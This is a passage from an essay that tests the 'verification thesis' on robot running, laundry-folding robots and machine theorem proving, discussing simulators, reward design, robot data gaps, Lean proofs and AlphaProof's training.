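Evolution seems to give colts a useful prior for walking, whereas ANYmal's controller needed about 800 hours of simulated practice. But a computer can simulate those 800 hours in 20 minutes, so a skill that took evolution a very long time to build doesn't have to take a machine long to learn.

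### Unlimited attempts and an automatic check

The data account also explains these results poorly, at least if data means recorded examples. Rudin and colleagues used no recordings of animals walking. Humanoid researchers use recordings of people, but very few. Huang and colleagues trained their sprinter with 268 seconds of them. Olkin, Compton and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Autonomy*, built a running controller from a single human demonstration. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPRINT*, describe a shortage of running data that a humanoid's body can follow, but they still got a small humanoid to reach 6 metres per second.

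The simulator did, in a sense, produce the missing data. But a recording shows a learner what to do, while a simulated robot at the start of training mostly produces examples of falling over, which are useful only when something scores them. If "data" includes every scored attempt, the data account no longer differs from the verification thesis.

The simulator gave the researchers as many attempts as they wanted and an automatic check on each one. Only Karpathy's conditions cover both, so it matters which of the two made the difference.

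Experience with real robots suggests that the main problem was getting enough attempts. People have long had good ways to check running, and a stopwatch costs almost nothing. But in 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues lacked a robot that could fall thousands of times without breaking. A laboratory with a few dozen robots might manage 34 days of practice, but researchers rarely get the reward right the first time, and every change requires another 34 days.

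A stopwatch is still a much poorer check than a simulator. It gives one number at the end of a run, while the simulator can score every movement, fifty times a second. The simulator also provides quantities that the real machine can't easily measure. The sprinting humanoid has sensors for its joints and the tilt and rotation of its body, but none that directly measures its forward speed, for which the simulator has an exact figure.

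Two experiments separate the effect of the number of attempts from the effect of the quality of the check. Rudin and colleagues kept the reward the same and varied how much experience went into each adjustment of the network. More experience per adjustment produced a better controller, but training took longer.

Huang and colleagues instead kept the simulator and the network the same and changed how they scored turning. The usual score compares the robot's rate of rotation with the commanded rate. But above about 4 metres per second, a running robot's body twists left and right with every stride, so its rotation at any moment is a poor measure of whether it is following a bend. The researchers scored its direction of travel, which changes more slowly.

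They then told both versions to run at 6.5 metres per second around a circle with a radius of 18.6 metres. The robot trained on the new score leaned into the bend and turned with a radius of 24.2 metres, while the one trained on the old score stayed nearly upright and turned with a radius of 146.7 metres. In Wei's terms, the old check was too noisy. This comes close to the proper test that the verification thesis had lacked, and the robot trained with the better check performed much better.

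A second comparison in the same work shows that a check can fail without being noisy. Each kind of movement normally had its own network to score how much the robot moved like a person. When one network scored all four kinds, the robot barely turned on the spot, rotating at 0.08 radians a second instead of the commanded 0.6 and keeping both feet on the ground 97% of the time. The shared network scored how closely a movement resembled any of the recordings, some of which showed people standing still. Turning properly still earned slightly more reward in total, but the difference was too small for the robot to learn the steps.

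Neither ingredient, therefore, would have been enough by itself. The results favour the broad form of the verification thesis, in which attempts must be easy to make as well as easy to check, over a narrow form that is only about checking. They also depend on a simulator accurate enough that what the robot learns in it works in the real world. That accuracy is easier to achieve for a stiff leg on firm ground than for fingers on cloth.

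### What a flat track leaves out

Moravec's best defence is that legs evolved to do much more than run in a straight line on a flat track. An animal has to cross mud and rocks, get up when it falls, travel far on little food and stop before it reaches a cliff. Perhaps sprinting is a narrow, well-defined part of movement, as chess is of thinking.

Robots have made progress on rough ground, but at lower speeds. In simulation, ANYmal almost always climbed 20-centimetre steps, which are close to the highest its legs allow, but it couldn't climb slopes steeper than about 25 degrees. The humanoid trained by Olkin and colleagues ran outdoors and avoided obstacles, but its top speed was 3.3 metres per second, compared with Tiangong Ultra's average of 11.6. Huang and colleagues trained their sprinter only on mildly uneven ground, and it runs without cameras, so it would need new sensors before it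 could use stairs.

Running fast also leaves a robot with little spare strength to recover from a disturbance. Huang and colleagues gave their simulated sprinter sudden shoves that changed its speed by one metre per second. It recovered from every shove when running at 5.5 metres per second, but at 6.5 it recovered from only 72% of the sideways shoves and 56% of the backward ones. The test didn't include human sprinters, who might not do much better.

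The usual training gives a robot no practice at getting up after a fall. In the method Rudin and colleagues used, a fall ends the attempt and the program puts the robot back on its feet. At the Beijing games, people put the robots back on their feet. In *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time*, Smith (2026) describes robots that needed help after running into the padded wall at full speed.

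We can learn little about energy use from the races. A 70-kilogram person uses roughly 1,500 kilocalories in a half-marathon and gets rid of the heat by sweating. Lightning needed liquid cooling, but neither that nor its finishing time shows whether it used more or less energy than a person. Engineers do have to limit energy use. Huang and colleagues had to penalise it to keep the motors within their capacity, and Tien Kung Omni's strange posture was a way to save power.

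The trouble with stopping may have more to do with the rules of the race. The clock stops at the finish line, so a team gains nothing if its robot stays on its feet afterwards. Lightning finished the 100-metre final in 8.83 seconds and then stood steadily, according to 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人闪电百米大战跑出8秒83，刷新可靠性上限* (2026). Lightning was 0.19 seconds slower than the winner, so a robot could run at close to record speed and still stop.

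These gaps would be better evidence for Moravec if they lasted. Developers can easily check in a simulator whether a robot has stopped, stood up again or used too much power, so they can add each of these to the reward. The verification thesis therefore predicts that robots will soon improve at all three, while the evolutionary account predicts slow progress. Mud, loose gravel and a dog running across the path are harder for either kind of training, because a developer has to build a convincing version of each before a simulated robot can practise on it.

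## Robots that work with their hands

Anyone can see at a glance whether a towel is neatly folded, yet for decades nobody could build a machine that folded one well enough to sell. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, spent years teaching a robot to fold a towel, according to Michigan Public (2022). The Japanese company behind Laundroid, a $16,000 folding machine, filed for bankruptcy in 2019. FoldiMate showed a rival machine several times at the CES trade show but never delivered one. 贾 blames these failures mainly on high cost and poor reliability. If a person's glance counts as an easy check, towel folding is the hardest case for the verification thesis to explain.

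Towels are hard for robots to handle because they keep changing shape. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, explains in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* that a towel has no fixed geometry to memorise and no single correct place to grip it, and that a slight slip of a finger can make the cloth bunch up or fall. Engineers used to split such jobs between programs, with one finding the object, another planning a movement and a third carrying it out. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that this approach failed where one program passed its results to the next. A mug's position and angle are most of the information a planning program needs, but no short description of a crumpled towel is as useful. Hausman's company instead trains a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs arm movements.

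### Benjie Holson's household challenges

In 2025 Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of household chores, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five events: doors, laundry, simple tools, fingertip work, and anything wet or slippery. The company Physical Intelligence attempted the tasks that December. It had not chosen them, and no robot had demonstrated them before, so this was a fairer test than most robot videos.

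The company collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks. Turning a sock inside out took about eight. It then fine-tuned a version of π0.6, its general-purpose robot model, which means that it gave the pretrained model a short course of extra training on each chore. The robots managed the gold tasks in three events, by going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. In the other two they reached silver. The gold tasks there were hanging up the inside-out dress shirt and peeling an orange, and the robot's gripper could physically do neither. (It did peel an orange with a metal tool, which broke the rules.)

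The robots' 52% success rate and 72% average progress are the company's own figures. The model without robot pretraining, which completed none of the chores and averaged 9% progress, was a standard vision-language model. It had learned from images and text but had never controlled a robot before the company fine-tuned it on the same chores.

This comparison isolates the effect of earlier robot data, because a person could check equally well whether either model had cleaned the pan. Neither model learned from these checks, since both only copied demonstrations and the checking came afterwards. The difference between them was their earlier experience of moving robot arms. A closely related model had tens of thousands of hours of such demonstrations, according to *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). A few hours of demonstrations with greasy pans can teach a model a good deal if it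 has already learned to grip, push and wipe, but almost nothing otherwise.

Physical Intelligence interprets Moravec's paradox as a problem of scarce data. The company compares describing a task to a machine in a programming language to telling a student how to play the violin. The student still has to practise. A robot is worse off than the student because it can't yet do the simplest parts of the task, so an instruction like "pick up the knife" doesn't help if it has never held anything. Even computer vision systems learned largely from captions and labels, which record only what people can put into words.

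The experiment supports this reading, but it varied only the data, so it can't rule out that better checks would have made a difference. A defender of the evolutionary account could also say that pretraining gave the robot a crude substitute for what people inherit.

One customer's results support the same conclusion. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) published figures from Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Adding Weave's recordings to the pretraining of π0.6 cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50% per load of laundry. Both versions of the model were also fine-tuned, so a robot seems to benefit from seeing relevant movements early in training and not only at the end.

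### The robot data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage in a 2025 article for *Science Robotics*, *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics*. The 100,000 years is roughly how long a person would need to read the text that trains a large language model. Ten trillion words, for example, would take about 95,000 years at 200 words a minute without a break. Tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations amount to roughly two to eleven years. By this measure, language models have had about 10,000 to 40,000 times as much training material as robots.

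The measure is odd because an hour of reading is very different from an hour of robot work. In an hour, a person reads 12,000 words, which take up about 70 kilobytes. A robot with three cameras produces far more data than that in a second. But most of what a camera sees doesn't change from one moment to the next, and a robot learns less from folding the same shirt a thousand times than from folding a thousand different garments. The true gap could be smaller or larger than Goldberg's figure.

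Most robot companies accept that there is a data gap and look for cheaper ways to fill it. A person steering a robot produces at most an hour of data per hour of work, and ties up the robot. Video of people is much easier to get. Dyna Robotics (2026) reported training its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video, or about 114 years, which is enough to bring Goldberg's ratio below 900. But video doesn't show how hard a hand pressed, and a robot with a two-fingered gripper can't directly copy a five-fingered grip.

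Sunday, the company whose robot folded garments in unfamiliar homes, tries to get around the second problem with a glove. According to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), the glove costs about $200 to make and has nearly the same structure and sensor layout as the robot's hand. Volunteers wear it while doing chores, so their movements carry over to the robot more exactly than movements in a video would.

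Hausman's more ambitious answer is that a robot can record data while it earns money doing useful work, which makes the cost of collecting the data negative. He expects this source to provide more data than the internet in the long run. Goldberg proposes something fairly similar, with engineers using conventional methods to make robots good enough to deploy and then learning from what the robots record at work. He and Hausman disagree mainly about how to make a robot good enough to start. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence itself was seeking investment at a valuation of about $20 billion, but Bloomberg's sources said it had no revenue yet, as reported by Dina (2026) in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*.

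Goldberg's figure also measures how much data language models used, which may be far more than a robot needs. Developers usually build robot models on networks that have already learned from the web's text and pictures, so the models start with some knowledge. Sunday's robot learned to fold laundry from far less than 100,000 years of recordings. The data gap therefore matters less for a robot with one job than for one meant to do whatever its owner asks.

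### Learning from practice

Robots that only copy demonstrations tend to inherit the demonstrators' speed and mistakes. Amin and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, built π\*0.6 to improve on its demonstrations through reinforcement learning on real robots. After the usual pretraining and some demonstrations of the task, the method has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person records whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over the controls to correct mistakes.
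2. A second, smaller network learns from these records to predict, at any moment, how many steps remain before the robot succeeds. Failed attempts count as extremely long ones.
3. The training program uses the predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected. It always marks human corrections as better.
4. The main network trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the marks attached. When the robot goes to work, the network receives the "better" mark as part of its instructions and produces the kind of action that goes with it.

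The calculation in the third step deducts one point for each step the robot takes, and the robot takes 50 steps a second. Suppose the second network predicts that 500 steps remain, and one second later it predicts 400. The robot has taken 50 steps and come 100 closer to finishing, so those actions score 100 − 50 = +50. If the shirt had slipped and the prediction had risen to 600, they would have scored −100 − 50 = −150.

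The second network is a trained verifier that turns a single result at the end of an attempt into a score for every movement. This solves much of the problem in Karpathy's Pong example, where training penalised even the good moves in a losing game. When Amin and colleagues plotted the network's predictions for a failed attempt, the predicted outcome worsened at the points where the robot made mistakes.

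But this verifier depends on people. Human raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, and the program combined their ratings to classify it as a success or failure. The network gets more use out of each human check but doesn't replace it.

The robots improved after surprisingly little practice, again by the company's own figures.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts in each of two rounds | After both rounds |
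|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 | 50% more successes an hour |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 600 seconds | 600 alone, 360 with a person correcting | Twice as many successes an hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 200 seconds | 600 | 97% success |

On two harder tasks, making espresso and folding a wide variety of clothes, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. The robots succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, which the researchers scored on button-up shirts, one of the most difficult items. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

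The collar test is the best evidence here for the verification thesis. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often led the earlier model to fold it with the collar facing down, and they counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. The robot learned only from its own attempts, judged by this stricter standard, without new demonstrations or corrections, and the fault almost disappeared.

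Even with a good check, the robot needed a suitable way to learn from it. Amin and colleagues applied two established reinforcement learning methods to the same laundry attempts and verdicts, but struggled to get either to outperform the model that had only copied demonstrations.

### What one attempt costs

Each T-shirt attempt lasted no more than 200 seconds, so the two rounds took at most 33 hours of robot time, or just over eight hours if split evenly among the four robots. The boxes took at most 320 hours, with an expert standing by for up to 120 of them. Both totals are less than the roughly 800 hours of practice that a simulated ANYmal gets in 20 minutes. So little practice was enough only because the robots were already fairly competent when they began.

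Besides taking time, each attempt requires somebody to prepare for the next by crumpling the shirt, flattening the box or cleaning up the coffee grounds. Some tasks, such as peeling an orange, can't be undone. Amin and colleagues list resets, along with labelling and corrections, as human work that their system still needs. They suggest that robots might eventually do some of the resetting themselves.

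Mistakes can also do damage. The coffee robot failed an attempt if it spilled coffee or dropped the portafilter, the handle that holds the grounds. Companies have started with laundry partly because such accidents matter less. Jia cites the roboticist Ayanna Howard, who points out that dropping a garment usually does it no harm. A folding robot can also stay in one place while people bring it the clothes, so it avoids pets, children and furniture. Hausman likewise thinks that tasks where a failure could be catastrophic may not be the best ones to start with. A robot can't learn those tasks by making thousands of mistakes, even if somebody could easily check the results.

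Grasping is an exception. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that an earlier project, QT-Opt, trained robots on more than 580,000 real grasps. A grasp takes seconds, a sensor or camera can detect whether the gripper is holding something, and the robot can reset the task by dropping the object back into the bin. Folding a shirt has none of these advantages, though both skills use the same arms and a person can judge either one instantly. Karpathy's three conditions predict this difference, but the evolutionary account doesn't.

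### Why a simulator helps legs more than hands

An accurate simulator would remove most of these costs and check the results automatically, as simulators did for walking, but one for hands is much harder to build.

A simulated leg is a few stiff parts joined by motors, and a few dozen numbers can describe its position and movement. A realistic simulated shirt may need thousands of points, each pulling on its neighbours, and the program has to work out where the layers slide, stick or catch on each other. Cotton, wool and polyester behave differently, and washing changes them. Liquids are at least as hard to simulate, because they splash, split and run together. Simulating peanut butter means modelling how it clings to both the knife and the bread.

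Contact is hard to simulate even when the objects are stiff, because forces change abruptly when two surfaces touch. A small error in the simulated friction can determine whether a key stays in the gripper or slips out. A walking robot can usually carry on after putting its foot down a centimetre off target, but a gripper trying to lift one layer of a T-shirt may pick up two layers, or none, if it is off by a millimetre. Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg therefore rely heavily on real robots, and argue that simulated data alone can't prepare a model for the physical world.

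The lack of a good simulator hurts robots twice, by making attempts scarce and by leaving people to do the checking.

### Separating the examples from the verdicts

Practice gives a robot both new examples and new verdicts, so the gains of π\*0.6 could come from either. A later model allows a better comparison. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a single general model on a mixture of good and clumsy demonstrations, human video, web data and the robots' own attempts, including failures. A network that simply copies such a mixture learns a mediocre average. The researchers avoided this by labelling the recordings with how long the attempt took, how good it was on a scale of one to five, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that point. People supplied the quality and mistake labels. When the robot works, its instructions specify quality five, no mistakes and a fast time.

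The researchers then trained two reduced versions, one without the labels and one without the recordings of robots' own attempts. Both did worse than the full model on every task in the comparison, and the difference was largest in successes per hour.

The first version tests the verification thesis fairly directly, since it had the same examples without the judgements of which were good. The second tests the data account. The results support both explanations. However, the labels matter so much partly because the recordings include a lot of bad work, and a company that kept only excellent demonstrations would presumably need them less. The time label also measures speed, not whether the robot did the job properly.

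The full π0.7 matched the practice-trained specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, without any extra training on those tasks. It also completed more boxes and varied laundry items per hour than they did. But its training data included attempts that π\*0.6 had made while practising and that people had already checked. Because π0.7 learned from the results of that practice and verification, its performance isn't clear evidence that data works better than practice.

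It could also transfer some skills to unfamiliar equipment. Ai and colleagues had it fold a T-shirt with a pair of industrial arms that were longer and much heavier than those in most of its training. Its training included no examples of these arms doing laundry. They reported that it did as well as expert operators making their first attempts with the arms. When a person talked it through each step, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task missing from its training.

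### Robots at work in late 2026

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who can upload recordings and adapt a model to their own robots. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lists uses as varied as loading dump trucks in Utah and smoothing the edges of machine parts. The developers generally recorded demonstrations, trained a model, tested it and used its failures to decide what to record next. A person can do this checking because there are only a few rounds.

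The highest reliability figures come from robots with narrower jobs. In November, the French startup Gobano reported that its purpose-built robot had folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate. It worked at 68% of a human worker's throughput (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*). Eighteen months earlier, Robotics and Automation News (2025) had reported similar results for Dyna-1, a napkin-folding robot from Dyna Robotics. All the figures below are the companies' own.

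| Company | Date | Work | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna Robotics | May 2025 | More than 700 napkins in 24 hours | Over 99.4% | 60% of human speed |
| Sunday | July 2026 | 785 garments in unfamiliar homes | 99.1% | Median of 2 minutes 13 seconds |
| Gobano | November 2026 | Towels for 18 hours | 99.5% | 68% of a worker's throughput |

Folding may have improved more in a year and a half than the small difference between the first and last rows suggests, because Gobano's robot had to pull large towels out of a heap, and a towel is harder to handle than a napkin. The human standard may also differ. Dyna-1 took about two minutes per napkin, so the person in its comparison must have needed more than a minute, which seems slow even for a restaurant. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, told Business Insider that such comparisons are like apples and oranges, because companies use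 different robots, objects and rooms and don't say how many attempts their videos took. Sunday has proposed a reporting standard to fix this, and its own robot was the first to meet it.

Sunday's later trial was closer to ordinary life. Over several weeks that autumn, its robot folded 1,860 garments in 20 homes it had never been in, according to *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026). It worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. If each garment took as long as in the July test, the trial involved about 69 hours of folding, and people steered the robot for only about eight minutes. The 99.8% figure doesn't measure how well the robot folded, since it could fold a shirt badly without anyone taking over.

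Both robots used some kind of feedback while learning or working. Sunday trained its robot on the glove recordings, then had it practice on the company's test rigs, where it repeatedly tried tasks and corrected its errors. Gobano calls the ability to notice and fix a mistake a core part of its system. Its chief executive, Ziad Khoury, wrote that the robots "try, fail sometimes, but eventually get there". Retrying could explain how a robot reaches 99.5% while working at two-thirds of a person's pace.

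Other companies claim similar reliability on a wider range of work. In April, Generalist said its GEN-1 model had reached "production-level success rates" on many physical skills, and Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) put the figure at 99%. If each step were 99% reliable, a 20-step job would go wrong about 18% of the time unless the robot could recover.

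### Hands, touch and wear

Some obstacles are in the hardware and have nothing to do with examples or verdicts. Newman (2026) starts *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* with the hand. A human hand can move in roughly two dozen independent ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands can now move in as many as 27 independent ways, but none combines a human hand's flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Newman writes that companies have fit thousands of touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but that nobody has made them tough enough for heavy use.

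Rodney Brooks gave touch even more weight in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks argued that companies hoping to teach robots from videos of people are collecting the wrong data, because video doesn't record what the fingers felt. Speech recognition and computer vision could draw on decades of work on capturing sounds and images, but nothing comparable exists for touch. The essay describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match, even though they could see normally.

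Hausman thinks the hardware was never the main problem. He says that more than ten years ago, robots could clean a whole house if a person steered them, and even simple grippers could have chopped vegetables. The person usually had no sense of touch through the controls. If someone can do a chore by steering a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that chore, and whatever is missing must be in the program that controls it.

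Two of Holson's challenges, hanging the dress shirt and peeling the orange by hand, were beyond the gripper, so no amount of data or checking would have helped. People demonstrated the other chores by controlling robots, so the robots were physically able to do them. The robots still failed in nearly half of the attempts, and their hands can't have caused all of those failures. A better hand might still have made the chores easier to learn, since a person can make up for a clumsy gripper with judgement that the model lacks.

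Brooks's argument is more convincing for finer work than for laundry. By late 2026 robots could fold towels and shirts reliably despite having far less sense of touch than people, but folding cloth doesn't require much precision, and a robot can try again after a bad grip. A robot threading a needle or striking a match would have much less room for error, and its fingers would often block the camera's view of the point of contact. Part of Brooks's objection is about data, because there are few good touch sensors and therefore few touch recordings to learn from.

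Newman's list also covers much more than dexterity. A robot has to pick one object out of a crowded cupboard, change its plan when a bolt is stuck, and know where a household keeps its things. A nursing-home robot would need to tell a resident's normal limp from the start of a fall. Language models, which are better at planning and common sense than any earlier robot software, may provide some of these abilities, but they learned from writing rather than from physical work.

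Robot hardware seems to be lasting longer. Heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* describes three humanoid robots that sorted packages for eight days without a hardware failure, and 周 reports that Sunday's robots had none during their weeks in people's homes. But a robot working Gobano's 18-hour shifts would pass 200 hours in less than two weeks, and a household would expect one to last for years. Fingertips get the most wear because they rub against everything the robot handles. If their sensors wear out quickly, a company has to choose between replacing them constantly and training its robots to work without touch.

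## Mathematical proof

Mathematics is recent in evolutionary terms and easy to check, so the evolutionary account and the verification thesis both predict that it should be easy for machines. The eventual success of machines at mathematics therefore favours neither account, and the timing of that success is a better test.

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had set out to derive mathematics from logic. Within a few years a program by the logician Hao Wang had proved more than 200 of the book's theorems in minutes. In 1961 James Slagle's SAINT solved 84 of 86 calculus problems, most of them from MIT's freshman exams. Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would discover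 and prove an important new theorem within ten years, but they were far too optimistic.

### What a proof checker does

In 1967 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The most widely used checker among mathematicians today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops it. Lean works on much the same principle as Automath. Here is a complete Lean proof that if two statements are both true, they are also both true in the opposite order:

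```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The letters p and q stand for any two statements, the symbol ∧ means "and", and h is a proof of "p and q", which the theorem takes as given. The second line is the proof. Lean checks it as follows:

1. A proof of "p and q" has two parts, so h.left proves p and h.right proves q.
2. The angle brackets join two proofs into a proof of both statements, in the order written. The second line therefore proves "q and p".
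3. The theorem was supposed to prove "q and p", so Lean accepts it.

If someone wrote h.left before h.right, the second line would prove "p and q", and Lean would reject it. Proofs of hard theorems need far more steps, but the checker still just applies fixed rules and compares the result with the theorem's statement. Checking a formal proof takes none of the skill needed to find it, unlike checking whether a photograph shows a cat.

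By 1977 Bert Jutting, a student of de Bruijn's, had used Automath to check an entire textbook on the foundations of the number system.

### Fifty years with a perfect checker

Proof checking meets most of Wei's conditions about as well as any task can. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid formal proof, and a computer can check one quickly, check thousands at once, and almost never make a mistake. Yet machines did not start proving hard theorems soon after Automath, which suggests that good checking is not enough.

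People supplied nearly all the proofs and computers checked them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians had already proved in 1976. In 2021 Lean confirmed a difficult argument by the mathematician Peter Scholze, who wasn't entirely sure of it. Johan Commelin, who led that effort, had expected it to take a year or more, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). Checking took little computation, but somebody first had to write the proof in a form the computer could read.

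One exception came in 1996, when a program by William McCune settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The search took about eight days. But the problem consists of a few short equations, so a program could make a lot of progress by systematically combining them.

Trying every possible proof is impractical for most theorems, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If there are 100 possible moves at each step, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible ten-step proofs. A computer that checked a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. The real number of choices is larger, since a proof can introduce any formula as an intermediate step. Newell and his colleagues understood this problem in the 1950s and called exhaustive search the "British Museum algorithm", after the joke about monkeys at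 typewriters eventually producing every book in the museum.

Good guesses can greatly shorten the search. If something could narrow the 100 moves to three that always included the right one, there would be only 59,049 ten-step proofs to try, and the same computer would finish in less than a tenth of a second. Even 20-step proofs would take less than an hour. The checker can't narrow the moves, and a learner whose attempts all fail learns nothing from the checker's rejections.

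In games, a learner can sometimes manage without a prior. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games. But in self-play someone nearly always wins, so even a beginner gets plenty of successes to learn from. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, which keeps the task at the right difficulty. Theorem proving has no opponent, so a beginner can keep failing without ever getting a success to learn from.

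The verification thesis is about training, and nobody could train a large network against a checker in 1977, so slow computers are also part of the explanation. A 2020 experiment separates the effect of the prior from that of the checker more cleanly than the history does. Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained language models to write proofs for an exact checker called Metamath. All the models used the same checker, but those pretrained on web text proved more theorems than those without pretraining, and pretraining on mathematical text helped more than pretraining on general text.

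### How AlphaProof learned

The clearest published account of how guesses and checks work together comes from Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. It describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. The researchers trained it in stages:

1. They pretrained a network with three billion adjustable numbers on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of computer code and mathematical writing.
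2. They trained it further on about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. After this it could look at an unfinished proof and suggest plausible next steps.
3. They used a separate language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, for a total of about 80 million statements to practise on.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. The network suggested steps and estimated how many more each line of attack would need, while a search program explored the most promising ones. Lean checked every step.
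5. Whenever Lean accepted a finished proof, the training program used it to make those steps more likely in future. The improved network then went back to the statements that had been too hard.

The translations in stage 3 were often wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, so AlphaProof could learn by proving or disproving it. AlphaProof also didn't need existing solutions to the million problems, because Lean could check every proof it attempted.

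Existing Lean proofs were a small part of AlphaProof's training, but they were essential to starting it. Most came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that every addition makes later proofs easier, because researchers can reuse existing definitions and theorems. Mathlib gave AlphaProof examples to learn from and results to build on. Nothing comparable existed for most of the fifty years after Automath.

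In July 2024 AlphaProof attempted that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that this was silver-medal standard. Together the systems would have scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of gold, but they took up to three days on some problems, while contestants get nine hours in all.

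For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the competition. It generated many variations of a problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and practised on them until it could solve the original. This is another way to get the early successes that reinforcement learning depends on. Even with this method, AlphaProof solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers described limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

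### From formal proofs to prose

The systems that reached gold-medal scores in 2025 wrote their solutions in ordinary mathematical prose within the contestants' time limits, and human experts graded them. The 2026 results came in several forms.

| Date | Result | What the AI system produced | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Olympiad, silver standard | Formal proofs | By computer, then by human graders |
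| July 2025 | Olympiad, gold standard | Prose | By human graders |
| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Prose | By outside mathematicians |
| July 2026 | Jacobian conjecture disproved | A formula | By a short calculation, then by Lean and Isabelle |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem solved | A proof with a Lean version | By Lean |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved | Lean only | By Lean and several independent checkers |

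The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős found a better grid that gives *n* raised to an exponent slightly above 1, but the exponent shrinks towards 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could prevent this. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had found arrangements in which the exponent doesn't shrink towards 1. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that it can be as large as 1.014.

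OpenAI does not mention a formal checker in its account. Nine mathematicians worked through the argument and published their own version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They report that the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt and that people then used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the writing.

The result depended heavily on what the model had already learned. Its proof uses number fields, which are systems of numbers that extend the ordinary fractions, and most of the tools it needed were already in the literature. While working, the model wrote that "Number fields deserve a closer look." People had tried number fields too, but Alon and colleagues point out that most experts probably believed the conjecture, so they had less reason to look for a counterexample. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces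 AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said that AI systems can try all the known methods and pursue them for longer than people can without getting overwhelmed. This is good evidence for the data account. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose rather than trained specifically for mathematics, but its announcement doesn't describe the training, so automatic checks may have contributed at that stage.

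### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a formula stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the formula can be reversed, so two different inputs never give the same output.

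On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

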